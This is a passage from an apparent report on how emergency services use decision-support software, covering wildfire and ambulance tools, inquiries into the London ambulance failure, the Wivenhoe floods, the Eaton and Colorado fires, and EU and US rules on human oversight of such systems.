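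The process did lead to some specific actions. At a group of fires in Colorado's San Juan National Forest, discussions of the long evacuation times prompted staff to order extra ambulances and aircraft for injured firefighters. At the Elkhorn Fire in Idaho, a new team and the line officers used the process to review the strategy they had inherited. They stopped building fuel breaks north of the fire because milder weather had reduced the threat. Managers might have made the same decisions without the process, but in both cases they did more than confirm an existing plan.

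In another Colorado decision, the line officers wanted to put out the small Mosca Fire directly. Before agreeing, they and the team asked the leaders of a hotshot crew, an elite firefighting unit, how they would do it. The crew's leaders explained their tactics and precautions and said they were confident. After some debate, the managers sent the crew in, and the fire stopped at about three hectares. One success doesn't prove the decision was wise, but the managers were right to ask the crew's leaders, because the software had no data on what this crew could do.

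A hotshot crew member at the San Juan fires nevertheless felt that such processes limited crews' discretion, and said that managers away from the fire "don't see the moment-to-moment opportunities that exist". A discussion that fixes tactics in advance can bind a crew just as an optimiser can. The process was meant to set strategy, but some interviewees said that people used it to decide where to put lines. Frontline firefighters were also often unaware of the process and didn't hear the reasons for the strategy, which would make it hard to recognise when those reasons no longer applied.

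All the fires in this study were quiet enough to allow meetings. Most interviewees said that extreme fire activity leaves no time for the process, and some suggested agreeing before the fire season on what most needs protection.

### A system for recording decisions

The Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) has a more formal role. Federal policy requires a decision in WFDSS when a fire outgrows the first response, or when managers want to use the fire partly for ecological benefit. The decision document sets out the area, what is at risk, the objectives, the course of action, the estimated cost and the rationale.

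One of its predecessors, the Escaped Fire Situation Analysis, dates from around 1980 and was closer to an optimiser. It favoured the strategy with the lowest total of firefighting cost and expected net damage. In an invented example, an all-out attack would cost $4 million and leave $1 million in damage, while a limited response would cost $1 million and leave $3 million. The analysis would favour the limited response, at $4 million against $5 million. Raising the damage estimate for the limited response to $4.5 million would reverse the result. Researchers found that the personal judgements of whoever filled in the analysis strongly influenced its results. Later systems gave managers more flexibility.

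In *Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) for full suppression*, Fillmore (2023) describes interviews with 46 Forest Service employees in the American Southwest, including line officers, firefighters, dispatchers and biologists. A small group, typically including the line officer, the incident commander, fire staff and natural resource specialists, usually met within about a day of a fire starting. Someone skilled with the software entered the information, but too few people had that skill. For fast-moving fires, some groups preferred to "publish first and refine second".

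The interviewees valued WFDSS for sharing information and recording their reasons. They found it more useful for fires they expected to manage for weeks than for those they simply wanted to put out. They also agreed that people should make the final decision. Noble and Paveglio (2020), in *Exploring adoption of the wildland fire decision support system*, similarly found that managers saw it mainly as a way to document decisions, and that actions on the ground could be disconnected from the documented decisions. In *Wildfire decision support tools*, incident teams used weather and fire models for planning and communication, but the models did not determine their decisions.

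WFDSS rates a fire's relative risk and recommends what type of team should manage it. Some experienced managers told Fillmore they were comfortable "gaming" the system so that its output matched their own judgement. One line officer had no difficulty departing from it openly: "I'm a selector of information and we make our own decisions." Others feared that if they departed too far from a recommendation and the fire went badly, people would trace the outcome to their override.

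That fear could explain some of the gaming. A manager who wants a local team when the software recommends a more qualified one can override the recommendation and defend the choice in writing, or lower a risk rating until the recommendation changes. Lowering the rating hides the disagreement. The compliance rate looks better, but the service loses the chance to learn whether the software or the manager was right, and the risk rating becomes less trustworthy. A rule that requires reasons for overrides will therefore work poorly if the same people can freely adjust the inputs.

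A new version of WFDSS became the official system in March 2025, and managers can now import the control-location and difficulty maps. It also keeps the software's recommended type of team separate from the local unit's. According to the release notes, *Releases*, users must complete a further assessment if either recommendation is for a highly qualified team. This makes open disagreement easier to record, though it doesn't stop anyone from adjusting the ratings. The notes also list "direct extinguishment" and "indirect confinement" as new strategies, but federal directions on full suppression in 2026 may limit the choice of strategy more than the software does.

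Rapid progress towards stronger recommendations seems unlikely. The system's home page, WFDSS (2025), announced an 80 per cent cut in development staff for the 2026 financial year, with no new features planned. Notifications and better displays of fire model results were among the improvements that still had no solution.

### What a comparison group would add

None of these studies compared similar fires with and without the software, so they can't show whether it saved lives, houses or money. Simply comparing fires that received Risk Management Assistance with fires that didn't would mislead, because it began with the largest and most complex ones. Those fires would probably have worse outcomes even if the advice was excellent.

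The people who took part may also differ from those who didn't. Beeton and colleagues couldn't calculate a response rate because nobody knew how many people had used the dashboard, and managers who ignored it had less reason to answer. Schultz and colleagues found that officers struggled to remember details of fires more than a year old. An officer who says the advice merely confirmed a decision may have forgotten how uncertain they were at the time.

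A success story has the same weakness. After intensive planning in spring 2017, Arizona's Tonto National Forest managed six large fires in line with strategies it had prepared for different zones. Three of those fires burned in 2018, when the weather was milder. To separate the effects of planning and weather, researchers would need to compare Tonto with similar forests that had the same weather but no such plans.

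Some managers trusted the tools more after seeing fires stop where the maps had rated control as likely. That evidence can mislead, because it may partly result from crews following the maps. If crews build their lines in the places the maps rate highly, fires will tend to stop there and not at other places that might have worked just as well.

A service could study these tools better by asking managers to record a plan before they open the dashboard and again afterwards, which would show how often the tools change decisions. When managers request more analysts than are available, the service could choose by lottery which fires get help first. Because a few huge fires cause so much of the damage, researchers might need many seasons to detect a difference in losses. They could get results sooner by measuring the share of fireline that the fire either never reached or burned over, provided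 they also checked that crews weren't saving effort by skipping sensible precautions.

### Positioning ambulances before the next call

Software can also make decisions before an emergency begins. Pettet, Baxter and colleagues, in *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response*, describe a system that decides where ambulances should wait for the next call. They developed it with community partners, using road accidents in Tennessee and the ambulance system in Nashville.

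The system first forecasts where accidents are likely from past accidents, traffic, weather and the shape of the road. This is difficult because accidents are rare in any one place. When the researchers divided Tennessee's interstate highways into segments and time into four-hour windows, more than 99 per cent of the combinations contained no accident, so a model that always predicted "no accident" would almost always be right but would be useless.

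To address this, the researchers grouped road segments with similar accident patterns, then rebalanced the data to give accidents more weight while preserving the differences in accident rates between groups. They tested several forecasting models by using each one to position ambulances for simulated incidents. The models with the best scores on standard statistical measures reduced response times less than some with worse scores. A service that buys a forecasting tool for its accuracy could therefore choose the wrong one, and should test it on the decision it will support.

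The next step is to place the vehicles. With 20 ambulances and 30 possible waiting places, there are about 7 × 10²⁵ arrangements, far too many to check. One version of the system divides the city into regions and allocates ambulances among them according to estimated waiting times. Within each region, it simulates what might happen next under different arrangements and concentrates on the most promising. In another version, each ambulance's computer plans where that ambulance should wait. It can keep working when communications are poor, but it has to estimate what the other ambulances will do. This version produced shorter average response times than a single central planner, and the regional version's were shorter still.

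Under both versions, dispatchers still respond to a call by sending the nearest available ambulance. Emergency agencies told the researchers that they faced legal constraints on doing anything else. Dispatchers can't easily judge from a call how serious an incident is, so sending the nearest ambulance protects patients whose condition is worse than it sounded.

This division of labour avoids many of the problems with binding recommendations. Crews don't have to read a screen while treating a patient, and they still make their own decisions at the scene. A supervisor who thinks a position is wrong can object before anyone is waiting for help, so an override does little harm. If the software makes a mistake, the service can usually correct it by moving the ambulance back.

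The software still influences which patients get help quickly. Suppose it moves an ambulance from a suburb to a busy junction. The dispatcher still sends the nearest vehicle to each call, but in the suburb that vehicle now takes 11 minutes to arrive instead of six. Pettet and colleagues warn that unfairness in past data can carry over into the models. Somebody therefore needs to check which neighbourhoods lose cover, even though no single dispatch decision looks unfair.

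Dispatchers under a nearest-vehicle rule also have little discretion to lose, because the rule already binds them. It is far simpler than an optimiser and doesn't settle every case. When two patients are waiting and only one ambulance is free, as in the Swedish trial, someone still has to choose between them. Pettet and colleagues describe the practical use of decision-support systems as still in its infancy, so shorter times in their tests don't establish that patients in a working service would wait less.

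Wildfire agencies can also do more of the planning before the season. In workshops, local staff combine the control-location maps with their own knowledge to divide a forest into blocks bounded by roads, rivers and ridges. They have time to challenge and correct the maps. But a boundary drawn in spring can become the default in August, when the ground may be much drier, so a commander still needs the freedom to depart from it.

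### Checking smoke alerts

In AI smoke detection, a person checks what the software has flagged before anyone responds. In March 2026 a camera in Arizona's Coconino National Forest picked up what looked like smoke. Human analysts checked that it wasn't cloud or dust before alerting the state's forestry agency and an electric utility. Firefighters contained the fire at about three hectares, according to an Associated Press story published by WTOP in May 2026.

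California's network of about 1,240 AI-enabled cameras also has human analysts check alerts, which reduces false alarms and helps train the software. Overriding these alerts is much easier than most of the overrides commanders face, because the analysts can see the same image as the software, they aren't also running an incident, and rejecting a false alert saves a crew a wasted journey. If they wrongly reject a real alert, however, they lose the early start the cameras are meant to provide.

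A meteorologist at the Arizona utility said that the system gave notice about 45 minutes before the first emergency call, on average. In California, crews have sometimes put out fires that nobody phoned in. These reports don't show how many of the fires would have stayed small anyway, and the average is a poor guide to towns, where residents usually notice a fire quickly. The cameras are also less useful in hurricane-force winds like those that drove the Los Angeles fires of 2025.

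Patrick Roberts, a researcher at RAND, pointed out that after a fire alert is verified, people still have to decide whether to send help at once, where to send it, and whether to consider evacuation.

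## What inquiries into real emergencies found

Inquiries into disasters can reconstruct decisions in more detail than trials or surveys can, because investigators can read the logs, replay the radio traffic and question the people involved. Software or a manual directed the decision-makers in London and Brisbane, while those in Los Angeles and Colorado mostly lacked information about the fire.

### London's ambulances, 1992

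Call takers at the London Ambulance Service traditionally wrote each emergency on a paper form, a conveyor belt carried the forms to a collection point, and allocators chose ambulances using notes on where each vehicle was. At seven in the morning on 26 October 1992, the service switched to software that chose the ambulances. At the worst point that day, callers waited an average of about ten minutes for an answer. By the next afternoon, the service had returned to a partly manual system.

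South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) traces the failure of the service's dispatch software step by step. The software was supposed to find the best ambulance for nearly every call, leaving only the most complex cases to a human allocator. It therefore needed accurate data on each ambulance's location and availability. A radio tracking system supplied the locations, and crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. Radio blind spots, overloaded channels and missed button presses introduced errors into this data.

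For months, staff had corrected these errors as they arose. They recorded calls on the computer but also printed them. In each of the city's three divisions, an allocator worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher. They updated vehicle records by hand and overrode the software where necessary. On 26 October managers took away the paper, separated the allocators from the radio operators, merged the three divisions and had staff use only the ambulances the software proposed.

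The software had not changed in any important way in the preceding weeks. This is good evidence that the staff's corrections had been keeping the system going, although it doesn't isolate the effect of discretion because so many working arrangements changed that morning.

Early in the morning there were few calls, and staff coped. As calls increased, the software lost track of more ambulances. It sent several to the same patient or failed to send the nearest one. That left fewer ambulances for the next patient, so the software had to search further away, and its calculations took longer.

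Each inconsistency also produced an exception message for staff to resolve. Unresolved messages generated more messages, slowed the system and scrolled off the top of the screen. Waiting patients rang again, and the software didn't recognise all of these calls as duplicates. Frustrated crews may have pressed buttons in the wrong order or taken a different vehicle, which would have made the software's information worse.

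Two attempts to help probably made things worse. Staff once cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the system, but this probably left more patients without an ambulance. Managers had also told staff to keep voice communication to a minimum. More orders then reached the vehicles as data, but crews and controllers were no longer talking to each other, so they didn't correct the wrong orders.

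The service carried fewer patients than its October average on both days, although managers said that the days had been unusually busy. Calls were only 6 per cent above average after the inquiry team adjusted for the extra repeat calls. The computers hadn't broken down. The team concluded that overall "the system did what it had been designed to do", and that the design had fatal flaws.

Shortly after two in the morning on 4 November, the system locked up because a programming error had gradually used up the server's memory. The backup didn't take over. Staff checked the voice recordings to make sure they had missed no calls, then went back to paper and telephones. There was little disruption, partly because few people were calling at that hour and partly because staff knew at once that they had to take over. On 26 October, the software had kept proposing ambulances. Laboratory experiments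 on the trade-off when automation fails often test complete breakdowns, but the London failures suggest that it can be much more dangerous when a faulty system keeps making recommendations.

The inquiry team mainly blamed management. The timetable was impossible, the supplier had never built a similar system, and the service tried to go from paper to full automation in one step. The software went live with 81 known problems unresolved, including 46 that managers had classed as likely to affect the service to patients or worse. Managers had repeatedly blamed crews for deliberately misusing the system, but the team found no direct evidence of this and thought misuse could have been only one of many causes.

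The team found that staff had kept some discretion that the software couldn't handle. Ambulance stations were used to deciding which of their crews to send, and some still did. Suppose the software picks ambulance A, but the station sends B because A's crew is restocking. The patient may get help sooner, but the software now has the wrong status for both vehicles, and its next choices will be worse. A service that allows overrides therefore needs a quick way to record them in the software. London's managers had instead bought a system that would perform worse if staff regularly questioned its choices.

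After 27 October, stations helped choose the vehicle again, and the service ran reasonably well for a week. The service had also added call takers, so the improvement didn't come only from restoring discretion. The team still wanted London to automate, but one step at a time and with a tested backup. It also noted that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death.

### Wivenhoe Dam, 2011

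Written procedures can bind people as tightly as software can. At Grenfell Tower in 2017, commanders kept for too long to the standard advice that residents stay in their flats. At Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, a manual set out how flood engineers should release water. In January 2011, heavy rain filled much of the space the dam kept free for floods, and the engineers eventually had to release large amounts of water while the river below was high. Floods damaged thousands of properties.

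The manual set out four strategies. When the engineers expected the lake to stay fairly low, they were to limit releases and keep rural bridges open. If they expected it to rise further, they were to put protecting urban areas first. At the highest levels, they had to protect the dam itself, even if the releases flooded the city. The manual worked much like prescriptive software because it turned a predicted lake level into a recommended objective.

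But the predicted level depended on which rain the engineers counted. Suppose, using invented figures, that the dam has room for 100 more units of water. Rain already on the ground will bring in 70 units, and the forecast rain would bring in another 60. If the engineers count only the fallen rain, they have 30 units to spare and can keep the bridges open. If they also count the forecast rain, they are 30 units short and need to start releasing water immediately.

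If the engineers wait and the rain arrives, they may have to release the water later and faster, when the river is higher. If they release it early and the rain falls elsewhere, they will have closed bridges and perhaps flooded some properties unnecessarily. Rainfall forecasts for a single catchment are often wrong, so it is reasonable not to treat them as certain, but ignoring a forecast amounts to predicting that no more rain will fall. If the forecast rain has an even chance of arriving, there is an even chance that the dam will be 30 units short.

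The engineers had forecasts from the weather bureau but relied mainly on rain that had already fallen. The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry found in its 2012 report that, for part of the weekend of 8 and 9 January, they had not used the strategy for protecting urban areas, though the manual required it. The commission also doubted their later account of which strategies they had used and when, and referred three of them to the state's misconduct watchdog, which cleared them. A record made at the time of which strategy they were using and why would have settled much of that dispute.

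The courts then considered whether the engineers had been negligent. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019), the trial judge found for a business whose store in suburban Brisbane had flooded, and against the dam's owner Seqwater, the water company SunWater, and the State of Queensland. The judge thought competent engineers would have taken the forecasts into account and released more water earlier. The law firm Maurice Blackburn explains that the defendants were vicariously liable, meaning they had to answer for the engineers' negligence.

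Seqwater and SunWater appealed, but SunWater and the state then settled, so only Seqwater continued. In September 2021 the New South Wales Court of Appeal allowed Seqwater's appeal in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021). Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021), another law firm's analysis, explains that the judges applied a lower standard of care, which Queensland law reserves for public authorities. They found that Seqwater had not breached this standard, under which an authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with the same functions could properly have considered it reasonable.

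The appeal therefore left much more to professional judgement than the trial had. A decision that most engineers would have made differently could fail the ordinary test of reasonable care but still pass the test for public authorities. But the ruling doesn't mean that relying on rain that had already fallen was the best choice, and a service that uses it as a reason to disregard forecasts would be misreading it.

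The commission's finding and the court rulings leave open how a manual should treat uncertain rain. The manual could have specified how likely the forecast rain had to be before engineers counted it, and who could depart from that figure. Without such a rule, engineers could follow the manual and still reach very different decisions by choosing different inputs, much as wildfire managers could change a recommendation by adjusting a risk rating.

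### The late warning in west Altadena, 2025

The Eaton Fire began in the mountains above Altadena, in Los Angeles County, on the evening of 7 January 2025. Another large fire had been burning in Pacific Palisades since the morning. According to LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials*, 19 people died in the Eaton Fire, all but one of them west of Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through Altadena. The county didn't order the area west of Lake Avenue to evacuate until 3.25 the next morning.

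McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) examined the county's warnings for both fires. The fire department then requested a closer look at the delay, which led to Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026). The times below come from Citygate's timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.15 p.m. | The fire starts |
| 6.45 p.m. | High winds ground all firefighting aircraft |
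| 7.26 p.m. | The county issues its first evacuation orders, none of them west of Lake Avenue |
| 9.08 to 9.52 p.m. | The fire moves west through the mountains, out of the commanders' sight |
| 11.49 p.m. | A battalion chief reports a building on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12.55 a.m. | A sheriff's deputy reports a house on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2.18 a.m. | Radio reports of fire spreading west lead commanders to consider more evacuations |
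| 3.25 a.m. | The county orders west Altadena to evacuate |
| 5.13 a.m. | The main fire front has crossed Lake Avenue |

Fire-spread models could have offered only limited help. Analysts enter the weather, vegetation and slope, but they also need regular observations of the real fire to correct the forecast. Most of those observations came from aircraft. The models also could predict spread only through vegetation, not through streets of houses. Citygate concluded that a forecast would not have been effective even if commanders had received one immediately.

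UC San Diego gives a more positive account of its own WIFIRE programme, which supplied responders with predictive maps during the January fires. That doesn't show that the Eaton commanders had a useful forecast for west Altadena.

Another forecast was far too low. McLaughlin and Kearney, reporting for Reuters, obtained a prediction by the electric utility SCE that a fire starting in Eaton Canyon that day could burn about 1,000 acres in eight hours if nobody fought it. The fire reached about 400 acres within two hours and eventually burned more than 14,000. SCE said its simulations might not have fully accounted for variations in wind and fuel. A commander who had to follow that forecast might have underestimated the danger.

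A map of the fire's spread could have helped commanders. FireGuard, a National Guard programme, uses thermal images to map where a fire is burning, roughly every 15 to 45 minutes. Its maps show the westward movement that the commanders couldn't see. Citygate says these images were not available to them that night, but Government Technology reported that county fire officials said they hadn't known about the programme. If so, poor preparation was part of the problem. The department has since adopted FireGuard.

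The county also had alerting software, Genasys, which divided the area into zones and sent messages to phones in the zones that staff selected. It didn't recommend whom to evacuate. The county signed an expanded contract for it only in November. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the McChrystal review found only four staff members had training in it when the fires began. But according to Los Angeles County's summary of the review (2025), the change of software did not appear to cause significant problems during the fires.

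### Who could order the evacuation

In practice, the incident commanders decided which zones to evacuate. They told a representative of the county's emergency management office, who relayed the list to the emergency operations centre, where staff sent the alerts. After the radio reports at 2.18, it took about 42 minutes to choose and relay the zones, and another 25 minutes to send the orders.

McChrystal Group found that the county's formal policies on who could decide were contradictory, and thought this had contributed to the problems with evacuations. Such confusion could slow an order, but in west Altadena most of the delay came before 2.18, while commanders did not yet think the area needed one.

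One reason was that the fire looked familiar to them. In 1993 a fire in the same mountains moved east at first, and firefighters stopped it before it got far into the communities below. The Eaton Fire also moved east at first, and the early evacuation zones, which extended west as far as Lake Avenue, seemed to leave a wide margin. But in 1993 firefighters had aircraft, and they did most of the work at or after dawn. The commanders in 2025 had the same first impression but no means to check it.

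Commanders were also overloaded. Between one and two in the morning, crews were dealing with about 30 building fires, and the operations chief was getting a request for help about every two minutes. From around midnight, commanders also worried about NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where a fire could have been catastrophic.

Fire department staff in the field may have suggested a wider evacuation earlier. According to Los Angeles County's synopsis of the McChrystal review, they recalled proposing shortly before midnight that the county evacuate the Altadena foothills as far west as La Cañada, but staff at the command post did not recall this. Citygate looked at text messages sent after a six-minute phone call at 11.24 and found that they concerned two zones in Sierra Madre, to the east. It said it could not verify the field staff's account.

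The texts are good evidence that Sierra Madre was the main concern, but they can't show everything the two people said on the phone. Citygate also disregarded recollections unless other evidence supported them. This protects against faulty memory, but a spoken warning that nobody acted on may leave no other evidence.

The reviews also differ on when the danger was visible. The Los Angeles Times reported that a timeline by the Fire Safety Research Institute included several radio calls, starting at 10.22 p.m., about fire spreading west towards Lake Avenue. Citygate thought that many of the fires in Altadena before midnight probably came from fallen power lines or branches, not from the main fire. The source of these fires matters for predicting where the main front will go, but is less important to residents when nearby houses are burning in a violent wind.

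### What the Los Angeles reviews blamed

McChrystal Group's review, which was not meant to assign blame, found a series of weaknesses in policy, staffing and technology rather than a single point of failure. Citygate went further and found "no failure" by the commanders to request evacuations sooner, given what they could reasonably have known at the time.

This is a fair way to judge people who couldn't see the fire. But it can excuse the organisation for not giving them better information, and it doesn't settle what commanders should do when they know they can't see. Citygate notes that the satellite maps it studied afterwards don't show the fire directly reaching western neighbourhoods before midnight. The commanders didn't have those maps, so they couldn't have used them to rule out danger in the west. They could have sent west Altadena a warning, which tells people to be ready but doesn't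 require them to leave. It wasn't county policy at the time to warn every zone next to an area under an evacuation order.

Whether the order was late also depends on which fire it is measured against. It came an hour and 48 minutes before the main front crossed Lake Avenue, by Citygate's account, but two and a half hours after the first building fire that McChrystal Group could confirm west of the street.

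Citygate recommended that at very dangerous fires, a specialist with no other command duties track the fire and advise on whether the strategy is still working. This would probably have helped more than giving commanders greater freedom, because they could already order an evacuation but had little time to look for evidence that their plan was failing.

### Four deaths in Colorado, 2026

On 27 June 2026, a wildfire in western Colorado, near the Utah border, overran five members of a helicopter firefighting crew. Emily Barker, Nick Hutcherson and Sydney Watson died that day. Nathan Matthews died of his injuries about a month later, and the fifth member survived.

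In Wyoming Public Media's *The feds investigated the deadliest incident this fire season*, Murphy Woodhouse describes the findings of the federal investigation. The crew had gone to two lightning-caused fires. Other fires nearby merged and travelled more than seven miles over mesas and through canyons in less than three hours, averaging nearly four kilometres an hour, more than twice the speed of the invented fire at the ridge road. A helicopter came for the crew but couldn't land because of the smoke.

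People on the ground assumed that an aircraft was watching the fire, but none was. Their assumption made the lack of a lookout more dangerous, because a crew that expects a warning may take silence as a sign of safety instead of posting its own lookout or leaving earlier.

The investigators described "pervasive cognitive task saturation", meaning people had more to do than they could manage. Dispatch relied heavily on trainees, and the communications equipment was old and unreliable. Woodhouse thought the most important factor was probably the extreme weather, which followed a long drought and a winter with very little snow.

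Nothing in these findings suggests that software gave the crew bad advice or that a rule stopped them from leaving. Knox, in *After deaths, advocates alarmed by wildfire crisis, strategies*, reported that the crew's employer, the US Wildland Fire Service, said firefighters had "the same discretion they've always had", despite a new policy of attacking fires early and putting them out quickly. But discretion to withdraw does little to help people who don't know that a fire is coming. Timothy Ingalsbee, a former firefighter who leads an advocacy group, wanted to know how far the new policy had influenced the crew's assignment.

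Software alone might not have helped, because the people meant to read it were already overwhelmed. An alarm that a fire had crossed a preset line could have taken less of their attention than another map, but someone would still have had to collect the data and reach the crew over a working radio.

The investigation ended without official recommendations. The agencies first posted what they called a working version of the report, with underlying causes and recommendations, and then replaced it with a final version that had neither. They said they had posted the first version by mistake but gave Woodhouse no reason for the omissions. The working version recommended more training for dispatchers, better communications, and a single aerial supervisor when several fires burn in the same area. That supervisor would have been responsible for knowing whether an aircraft was watching.

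### Hindsight and unnoticed successes

Inquiries are good at showing how a failure happened. The London team traced how a wrong vehicle location led to a bad allocation, then to a repeat call and a longer queue. No experiment had produced that chain, and a designer who knows about it can try to prevent it. But inquiries are much worse at judging how obvious the danger was, or how often the same way of working had succeeded.

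Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, after it has happened, as more predictable than it was. An investigator who knows that fire reached west Altadena will notice every report of fire moving west. The commanders heard those reports among many others, most of them about fire in the east. The London inquiry team acknowledged this problem when it wrote that pressure to succeed might have blinded managers to difficulties that "perhaps in retrospect seem rather more obvious".

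Suppose, again with invented figures, that on 200 windy nights somebody reports fire on the side of town where nobody expects it, and that on ten of those nights the fire later enters the town from that side. When such a report comes in, there is only a 5 per cent chance that the fire will do so. If an inquiry later examines one of the ten nights, the report will look like a clear warning that the commander ignored.

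Correcting for hindsight doesn't necessarily excuse the commander, though, because it can be wrong to ignore even an unlikely danger. At 5 per cent, warning the town is still worthwhile if failing to warn it before a real fire is more than 19 times as bad as warning it unnecessarily. That could easily be true of a message telling people to get ready, even if repeated false warnings might lead people to ignore the next one. It is less likely to be true of an order that sends thousands of cars onto dark roads. An inquiry should therefore ask whether the risk was high enough to justify acting, given what the commander knew.

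Investigators also have much more time than commanders, which makes comparing the two even less fair. The Wivenhoe engineers made their decisions over a few days. The hearings listed in the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019) ran from December 2017 to March 2019, and the trial and appeal judges still reached opposite results, partly because they applied different legal standards.

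Inquiries also rarely examine discretion that worked. In the months before October 1992, London's allocators overrode the software whenever they saw that it had chosen badly. Each correction may have saved a patient several minutes, but ambulances that arrive on time don't lead to inquiries. The corrections became visible only when managers made them so difficult that the system collapsed. Bad overrides can also go unnoticed if a commander ignores good advice and no harm follows.

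Fire services could learn more by reviewing some ordinary incidents as thoroughly as they review disasters. They could also show reviewers only what commanders knew when they made a decision. For example, a panel of commanders might receive everything the Eaton fire commanders knew at one in the morning, mixed with similar records from fires that never changed direction, and say whom they would warn in each case. If most of the panel would have warned west Altadena without knowing what happened next, that would be much better evidence of a mistake than the outcome itself.

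## Laws and doctrine on who decides

Inquiries judge commanders partly by the rules in force at the time. Laws on AI cover the software and the organisations that make or use it, and most of what they regulate in the emergency services happens in control rooms. Fire-service doctrine explains how a commander at the scene should reach a decision and when to depart from procedure, but it rarely covers advice from software. A commander who gets such advice at a fire may therefore find that neither set of rules clearly applies.

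### Emergency calls and dispatch in European law

The European Union's (2024) AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes software intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or to decide which calls they should go to first. It also lists systems for emergency patient triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care). Software like that in the Copenhagen and Swedish trials would probably qualify, since one classified calls and the other ranked patients waiting for an ambulance.

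The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Most systems already in use on that date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A fire service that installs a dispatch tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

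The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of both high-risk and non-high-risk emergency software.

| What the software does | Draft classification | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listens to calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps to classify the call |
| Transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords | Not on the list | It doesn't evaluate the call |
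| Models where a wildfire could spread | Not on the list | It has no link to dispatching |
| Predicts a wildfire's spread and recommends where to allocate staff | High-risk | It has a decisive role in where crews go |
| Interprets weather risks to help position crews in advance | On the list but exempt | Analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities |
| Shows a commander at the scene where casualties are | On the list but exempt | It presents facts without ranking patients |

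The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) on 19 May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version will not be binding. The draft states that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act.

### Advice to a commander at the scene

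The casualty display in the table is the Commission's only example of a tool that a commander would hold at the scene. It would combine reports from responders, drones and sensors, and might show each patient's body temperature. If it also told the commander whom to treat first, the reason for its exemption would no longer apply.

Software that recommends holding the ridge road most resembles the high-risk wildfire tool. People still make the decisions in that example, but the Commission classifies the tool as high-risk because it gives a "clear recommendation of staff allocation". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, as a general principle, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules just by pointing out that a commander has the final word.

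However, the list covers dispatching, and the six engines at the ridge have already arrived. A court could treat moving them to the road as another dispatch, or as a tactical decision that the list doesn't cover. Advice about whether to fight a house fire from inside or outside seems even less likely to be covered, because it doesn't send a crew to another incident. The Commission gives no example of such a tool. If the list excludes tactical decisions, software that recommends sending firefighters into a burning building could face lighter rules than software that sorts telephone calls.

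The draft classification roughly follows the three kinds of analytics. Recommendations about where to send people are listed as high-risk, forecasts usually are not, and descriptive tools are often exempt. A forecast is listed only if its maker specifically intends it to help decide when or where to send responders. An alarm that signals dispatchers to send engines when the chance of fire reaching a village passes 10 per cent would therefore be high-risk, while a map showing the same probability might not be.

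This distinction is reasonable, but it could leave out some dangerous software. In the space capsule experiment, even an aid that only diagnosed faults misled many of its users. Dispatchers could rely just as heavily on a fire-spread map sold for general planning.

The two wildfire tools are also hard to tell apart, because both help to position crews and people make the final decision with both. The Commission exempts one because it supplies "preparatory intelligence", but a ranked list of places at risk is close to a recommendation about where to put the engines. Vendors will have an incentive to describe their products as preparation.

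### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and decide not to use it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely. Makers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

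These articles don't necessarily give the incident commander the power to override. A service could name a control-room supervisor as the overseer and order commanders to follow the software unless the supervisor intervenes. The authority that the Act requires would then belong to the supervisor rather than to the commander, who can see the fire. The articles also set no minimum time for an override and don't protect anyone who overrides the software from later discipline.

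The requirement on automation bias is unlikely to achieve much alone. Skitka's students knew their aid could fail, and the space capsule researchers told participants to check their aid's diagnoses, yet many in both groups followed wrong advice. The 2026 amendment also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. A fire service could meet this duty with a short course and still have commanders who have never practised rejecting a recommendation.

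### American federal rules

The US Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies using such AI must test it in advance, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. The memorandum gave them a year to comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

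The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it can cover the Forest Service and the US Wildland Fire Service but not a city fire department or a county dispatch centre. Local services like these handle most American emergencies, and their commanders' freedom to override software depends mainly on state law and their own department's policy.

Even in a federal agency, it can be hard to tell whether an output was a "principal basis" for a decision. WFDSS, the system for recording wildfire decisions, recommends what type of team should manage a fire. Suppose it counts as AI, and a line officer reads the recommendation, talks to colleagues and picks the recommended type. The officer may have picked it because of the recommendation or may have already chosen it before reading the recommendation. An agency that records only the final choice can't tell whether the recommendation influenced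 the officer.

### The British decision control process

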